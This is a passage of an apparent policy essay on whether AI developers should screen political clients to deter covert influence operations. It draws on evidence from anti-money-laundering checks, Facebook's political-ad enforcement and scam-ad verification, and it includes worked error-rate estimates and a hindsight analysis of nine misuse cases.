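Users may have lost their accounts for reasons other than their passports. Meduza notes in a later article that the rules exclude employees of companies registered in Russia, even if they work elsewhere. A user might also have opened the account from Russia or used a VPN that made it look suspicious. And Anthropic asks only some users to verify themselves, partly because of signs of abuse, so those who uploaded passports may already have been more likely to lose their accounts, even if the passports played no part. But the system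 might also have treated a Russian passport without a foreign residence permit as evidence that the user lived in Russia. That would be a serious mistake, because exiles often have no other passport.

Anthropic could settle most of this by stating whether it treats a passport's nationality as evidence of location, and what a user can send to rebut that evidence. It wouldn't have to reveal its other signals.

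### Safeguards for each objection

| Objection | Safeguard | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Screening burdens lawful speech in advance | Ask about the sponsor, never the opinion, and keep ordinary access open during the check | Honest clients still have to answer |
| A law would force speakers to identify themselves | Limit it to paid work, start with one question, and exempt clients who face reprisals | Some covert clients will claim the exemption |
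| Officials may use the files or lean on the developer | Accept requests only in writing, tell the client unless the law forbids it, and publish the number of requests | Informal hints leave no record |
| Newcomers and small groups fail document checks | Accept references and give new groups a small allowance on the first day | A front can use the allowance too |
| The developer has political interests | Hide the client's party from the first reviewer and send refusals to outside reviewers | The content of a project may reveal the party |
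| Identity data may leak | Delete images after the check, keep only the result, and store client files apart from prompts | The supplier holds the images for a short time |
| Nationality may stand in for location | Accept residence permits, leases or work contracts, and state which rule the user broke | Some exiles have none of these papers |

A staff member who doesn't make the decision can hide the client's political party by blacking out the names of candidates and causes before the reviewer sees the contract. The reviewer can still check that a real client signed it and that the dates and payments match. If the contract raises no concern, nobody involved in the approval needs to know which side the client is on. A project that names critics or a minority needs a second reviewer who sees everything, because the first can't judge who might be harmed.

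Outside reviewers should include people from opposing parties and have no financial stake in the developer. They could examine every refusal in the month before an election and a random sample at other times, under the same confidentiality duties as the developer's staff. If a client campaigns against the developer's political interests, the developer could let the outside reviewers make the decision. The developer would then not need to see the client's contract and would only need to know whether the reviewers had approved the project and on what conditions.

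## Measuring how well screening works

A developer can easily count the forms it collects and the clients it refuses, but these counts mostly measure staff activity. If refusals double, the developer may have found more covert operators, or it may have become worse at recognising honest clients. Before it starts screening, it should therefore decide what screening is meant to achieve and spend a few months recording the same measures it will use later, for comparison.

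| Possible result | Measure | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer operations | Confirmed influence operations a year, across all the main developers | Better-hidden operations also lower the count |
| Higher costs for operators | Attempts and hours a tester needs to get a false client approved | Real operators may be more patient than testers |
| Faster attribution | Days from the first political request until the developer can name the operator and the paying client | A few easy cases can bring down the average |
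| Only more paperwork | Honest clients refused, and staff hours spent, for each operation found | Clients who never apply don't appear |

Anthropic's cases provide a rough baseline for attribution. LKM's fake news sites were publishing by 11 September 2025, and Anthropic did not disrupt any of the nine operations it described until at least December 2025, so LKM operated for at least eleven weeks before its ban. Anthropic never confirmed a paying client for LKM, BBS or the Kenyan marketer. If screening works, a developer should be able to name the client in some cases like these.

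### Evidence from money laundering

After decades of checking customers, banks still can't show that the checks reduce crime. In *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking*, a report for the United Nations, Pietschmann and Walker (2011) estimated that the proceeds of crime were about $2.1 trillion in 2009, of which $1.6 trillion was available for laundering through the financial system. They thought authorities seized or froze much less than 1 percent of the laundered money, probably around 0.2 percent.

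Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) found an even lower figure, with the policy affecting less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the underlying amounts: authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion a year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. The UN percentage also works out at roughly $3 billion, so the two studies differ mainly in their estimates of how much criminal money exists.

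Pietschmann and Walker found no "gold standard" for estimating laundering, and Pol called his own study's data poorly validated and its findings not definitive. In *Can the AML/CTF systems be evaluated without better data?*, Levi, Reuter and Haliday (2018) argued that there was no credible estimate of the total amount laundered, in any country or worldwide. Without one, nobody can tell whether the total has fallen.

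Even with better data, comparing compliance costs with seizures, as Pol's hundred-to-one ratio does, would leave out much of what the checks are for. A bank that frightens off a drug dealer prevents some laundering without any money being seized, and a bank's records may help convict someone whose money has already gone. The ratio also leaves out harms such as lost privacy and closed accounts, so the checks could be more or less worthwhile than it suggests.

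Official evaluations score countries on how well their anti-money-laundering systems work. According to the Basel Institute on Governance (2025), the average effectiveness score was 22 percent for preventive measures by banks and other firms, and 21 percent for stopping the misuse of companies, which includes making information on beneficial owners available to authorities. Both scores had fallen since 2021. They suggest that identifying beneficial owners is among the things countries do worst, but they don't measure the share of laundering that the checks stop.

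Reviews of the American system have been no more reassuring. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) describes a Government Accountability Office report, which found that agencies worked together against illicit finance but could not tell how much progress they were making. They had no overall joint goal, and nobody collected or assessed performance information. The same article covers a paper by Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter, who object that the usual measures, such as the number of suspicious-activity reports, count what the system produces. Banks have good reason to file too many reports because regulators can punish them for filing too few.

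Nazzari and Reuter, as quoted in RUSI's *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, also conclude that the system's failure to reduce laundering is "uncontested". This seems too strong, since Reuter had earlier helped to argue that nobody can estimate how much money is laundered. A safer claim is that there is no good evidence of a reduction after half a century of checks, which is still a poor result for such an expensive policy.

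A bank's anti-money-laundering programme can look adequate on paper while failing in practice, as TD Bank's did. The bank failed to monitor $18.3 trillion in transactions over ten years. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiracy charges over money laundering and faced more than $3 billion in penalties. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed judging banks' programmes more by outcomes than by procedures, but someone would still have to measure the outcomes.

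### Why deterrence is hard to see

A drop in the number of influence operations a developer finds can have several causes besides screening. Suppose a developer finds nine operations in one year, introduces screening and finds four the next year. Screening may have deterred five operators, or they may have moved to another developer, downloaded an open-weight model or learned to hide better. The developer's investigators may also have spent the year investigating hacking instead.

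A randomised trial is the usual way to separate such explanations. The developer could screen half of its political clients for six months and leave the other half unscreened. But covert operators are so rare that the trial probably wouldn't show whether screening deters them. If each half would normally contain ten and screening deters five in the screened half, the developer would find ten operators in one half and five in the other. Dividing fifteen operators between two groups by chance would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. This also assumes that the developer finds all fifteen, and that nobody in the screened half closes their account and applies again, hoping to land in the other half.

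Developers may find it easier to measure how much screening hinders operators. They could track what illicit sellers charge for an account that has passed the checks. They could also look at what operators write when they believe it is private. The Dark Clark team used ChatGPT to report to its superiors, and a similar report in which operators complained that a developer had asked for a client's contract would be unusually direct evidence that screening hinders them.

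### Facebook's record with political advertisers

The closest comparison that has been tested is the screening of political advertisers. After foreign advertisers posed as Americans during the 2016 US election, Facebook began requiring political advertisers to prove their identity and location and to declare who was paying. Advertisers had to identify their own political ads, and Facebook tried to find the ones they hadn't declared.

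In *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022) examined how well Facebook enforced its rules on political ads. Between July 2020 and February 2021, they collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 advertisers that had each run at least one political ad. They checked each ad again 14 days after first seeing it to see whether Facebook had taken it down as undeclared political advertising.

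Facebook had judged 72,678 undeclared ads to be political. Three of the researchers applied Facebook's own definition to a random sample of 300 of these ads from the US and considered 55 percent of them not political at all. If that share holds for the whole set, Facebook was right about only about 32,487 ads and wrong about the other 40,191. It also missed 116,963 undeclared ads from advertisers that were clearly political. Facebook therefore caught 22 percent of the undeclared political ads in this count.

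Even these figures may overstate how well Facebook's screening worked. The researchers disagreed about 23 percent of the sample, and the 32,487 decisions counted as right include those disputed ads. They unanimously classified only 22 percent of the sample as political. The count of missed ads also covers only advertisers with an obvious political purpose, so it leaves out a furniture shop that ran one ad against a tax.

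But the audit excludes Facebook's initial review, which rejected ads before anyone saw them. Facebook said it had turned away about 3.3 million US submissions this way before the election, although some may have been repeated attempts. The ads Facebook caught later were only 1.7 percent of all the political ads in the study, and advertisers had declared nearly all the others, as Facebook required. A model developer could reasonably hope for similar compliance from its clients.

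Many of Facebook's mistakes had little to do with politics. About a quarter of the sampled takedowns involved ordinary products and services. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes a Las Vegas car dealer's ad for its new models. Other takedowns involved health messages about COVID-19, where it was unclear whether an ad was trying to influence public opinion. Le Pochat and colleagues also had trouble applying that part of the definition. A developer that screened for "social issues" would face the same problem, which is another reason to limit screening to messages about governments, laws and candidates.

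Facebook also did much worse abroad. It missed 0.85 percent of ads from clearly political advertisers in the United States, but as many as 45 percent in some other countries. This matters for screening influence vendors because much of their work targets countries like Malaysia, Kenya and the DRC, where an American developer may have few reviewers who know the parties or the languages.

Facebook often caught ads quickly, 40 percent of them within a day. But more than 55,000 were active for over a week or had probably finished running before Facebook acted. The worst offenders could keep placing new ads, even during Facebook's temporary ban on all political advertising in the United States after the 2020 election. WXPR (2021) reported that over 70,000 political ads ran despite the ban. A developer that refuses a project but leaves the client free to start another can expect similar repeat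 violations.

The audit is limited as evidence about KYC because it tested whether Facebook could tell which advertisers needed to declare themselves, not whether the declared sponsor was the real one. An earlier study by Edelson and others found that advertisers could evade the rules with false disclaimers. Such evasion is closer to the problem of the hidden paying client, and nobody seems to have measured how common it is.

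Some clients fail to declare political work by mistake. *Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020) describes a system that researchers built during Brazil's 2018 elections to find undeclared political ads. Some of the advertisers they found had printed the disclaimer required by Brazilian election law, which identified them to readers, but had missed the step on Facebook's form for declaring an ad political. A developer that finds an undeclared political project should allow for the same mistake.

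### Scam advertisers in Taiwan and Singapore

Newer evidence comes from scam advertising, where some governments have made Facebook's owner, Meta, verify every advertiser. According to a Reuters investigation based on Meta's internal documents (Carrier Management, 2025), Meta's own tests showed that verification immediately reduced scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by as much as 29 percent. Taiwan's digital ministry reported much larger falls over the past year, of 96 percent for investment scams and 94 percent for ads impersonating people. But Taiwan had also begun scanning ads with its own AI system, opened a portal for reports and fined Meta, so verification alone can't explain these falls.

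Much of the harm moved to other countries. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same ads more often elsewhere, and Meta recovered much of the lost revenue. When a reporter set up trial scam ads for an article in the Taipei Times (2025), Meta's system ruled out showing them in Taiwan and Singapore but let the reporter choose the United States, Britain, the EU, India and Brazil.

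A covert political client can also move, by changing developers instead of countries, so the first measure in the table above counts operations across all the main developers.

Scammers are also easier to discourage than some influence vendors, because a check that adds expense can make a scam unprofitable. A ministry that wants to stop a pipeline doesn't need to make a profit, and can pay somebody to spend a week preparing documents.

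### One check at two scales

The following numbers are invented to show how errors add up. A developer has 500,000 organisations as customers, and 5,000 of them look political. Fifty of the 500,000 are covert operators, of which 20 look political and 30 look like ordinary businesses. A check catches 60 percent of the covert operators and wrongly refuses 5 percent of the honest customers it is used on.

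If the developer checks only the political clients, it catches 12 of the 20 operators among them (60 percent) and refuses 249 of the 4,980 honest clients (5 percent). If it checks everyone, it catches 30 operators and refuses about 24,998 honest customers. Checking everyone therefore catches 18 more operators but wrongly refuses 24,749 more customers, or about 1,375 for each additional operator caught.

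If the developer instead asks a follow-up question before refusing anyone, and four out of five of the honest clients who would have failed the check answer it satisfactorily, wrongful refusals fall from 5 percent to 1 percent. Everything else stays the same.

| Who gets checked | Wrongful refusal rate | Operators caught, of 50 | Honest customers refused | Honest refusals per operator caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
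| Political clients | 5% | 12 | 249 | 21 |
| Everyone | 5% | 30 | about 24,998 | 833 |
| Political clients | 1% | 12 | about 50 | 4 |
| Everyone | 1% | 30 | about 5,000 | 167 |

The follow-up question helps more than any plausible increase in the catch rate. If the check caught all 20 covert political clients but still wrongly refused 5 percent of honest ones, the developer would turn away about 12 honest clients for each covert client it caught. At the original catch rate, the developer would refuse fewer honest political clients than it caught covert ones only if its wrongful refusal rate were below about 0.24 percent, or one honest client in 415.

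In the first version, as in the earlier comparison with spyware, more than 95 percent of the refused political clients are honest. Up to 45 percent of Facebook's takedowns were correct, but Facebook was looking for something much more common.

Even a perfect check of political clients would miss the 30 operators who look like ordinary businesses. Checking every client would find more of them but cost much more. According to the Reuters investigation, a verification company quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser. At $20 per client, identity checks would cost the developer $100,000 for political clients and $10 million for all clients, not including contract review.

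The 5 percent in the example is a guess, but it is close to a rate measured on Facebook. In 2018, researchers tried to place 238 ads there that a reviewer might mistake for political ones, such as ads about Veterans Day events and national parks. Their paper, *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021), reports that Facebook wrongly blocked some of them, and Le Pochat and colleagues give the number as ten, or 4.2 percent. The 60 percent catch rate has no such support, because nobody has published a test of how many covert political clients a KYC check would find.

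### The nine operations under four checks

Without such a test, the nine operations that Anthropic described in September 2026 allow a rough judgement. The table below is a hindsight analysis, not a finding by Anthropic. It assumes every operator had to go through four checks: an identity document, a list of owners, a declaration of the paying client with a contract on request, and a description of the planned use. "Stop" means the check might have prevented or seriously interrupted the work. "Attribute" means it might only have helped Anthropic identify who was responsible.

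| Operation | Identity | Ownership | Paying client | Declared use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio coordinator, Central African Republic | Attribute | Attribute | Little help | Little help |
| LKM, France | Attribute | Little help | Stop | Stop |
| BBS, Turkey | Attribute | Little help | Attribute | Stop |
| Russian state-media staff | Stop | Little help | Attribute | Little help |
| Iranian propaganda bodies | Stop | Little help | Little help | Little help |
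| Operator in Bangladesh | Stop | Little help | Little help | Little help |
| MEK network | Attribute | Little help | Attribute | Little help |
| Kenyan marketer | Attribute | Little help | Attribute | Little help |
| UAE operator | Attribute | Little help | Little help | Little help |

Identity checks do better in these cases than might be expected. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the Iranian users would have needed documents from another country or someone abroad willing to lend theirs. The Bangladeshi operator would have had to pass the check 29 times. Three of the four Russian state-media users might have passed, but the fourth was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, and a simple name search would have given Anthropic good reason to ask about the work.

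The ownership check wouldn't have stopped any of the nine operators. It might have helped in the Central African case if the coordinator had applied in the radio station's name, since investigators had found that the Wagner Group created and funded the station. Most of the other operators were individuals, or firms whose ownership wasn't the problem. On this evidence, political screening needs ownership checks less than any other part of bank KYC, even though they are the most elaborate part.

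The paying-client check is most likely to work on LKM, an established agency that would have had to either produce a contract or claim that it ran about 70 news sites for its own benefit. However, it could have forged the contract. BBS may have had no client to name when it began, because it was still seeking a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator. A product demonstration would have been more useful for screening BBS, since a defensive tool has no obvious need to make a thousand fake accounts look as if real people had been using them.

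Members of the MEK network repeatedly used the phrase "per our contract", so there may have been a contract that Anthropic could have requested. But the MEK is a real organisation that campaigns openly, and it could have passed all four checks as an advocacy group without mentioning that it planned to impersonate an activist. The UAE operator's work depended on hiding the government's name, so the operator would presumably have denied having a client.

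At best, screening might have stopped five of the operations and only helped to attribute four others. This estimate is generous because several of the operators could have signed up as private individuals and never faced the checks. If LKM and BBS had also lied convincingly about their clients and plans, the number stopped would fall to three, and those three could have tried a proxy service.

Five out of nine is 56 percent, but that figure covers only operators that Anthropic had already caught, so it doesn't support the 60 percent in the invented example.

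### Testing the screeners

A developer can measure its own catch rate with the same kind of invented customers it might send to resellers. Over a year, outsiders could apply as 50 agencies with hidden sponsors, without the screening staff knowing that these were tests. If the staff caught 30, the developer's catch rate against clients like these would probably be between 46 and 74 percent. The number of attempts each tester needed to be accepted would also serve as the measure of operators' costs.

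Checking a random sample of approved clients would work less well. In the example above, eight covert operators would remain among about 4,740 approved political clients, so a sample of 300 would contain about 0.5 of them on average. An auditor could easily find none of them and conclude that the screening was excellent.

Wrongful refusals are easier to study because there are fewer of them. Three outside reviewers could read all 261 refusals in the example, as Le Pochat and colleagues did with their 300 ads, and publish how often they disagreed with the developer and with one another. The testers should also include honest but awkward applicants, such as a new group with no bank account or an exile with the wrong passport. Otherwise the developer could improve its catch rate by refusing anyone unusual.

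The developer should not know which cases outsiders will examine. Japanese regulators used to judge Meta by searching its public ad library for scams. Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were searching for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the suspicious ads they found. Within months they were finding fewer than 100 a week, and a prominent legislator said fraudulent ads were decreasing. Meta points out that it removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, so users did benefit. But the searches had become a much better measure of Meta's cleanup of those search terms than of how many scams its users saw.
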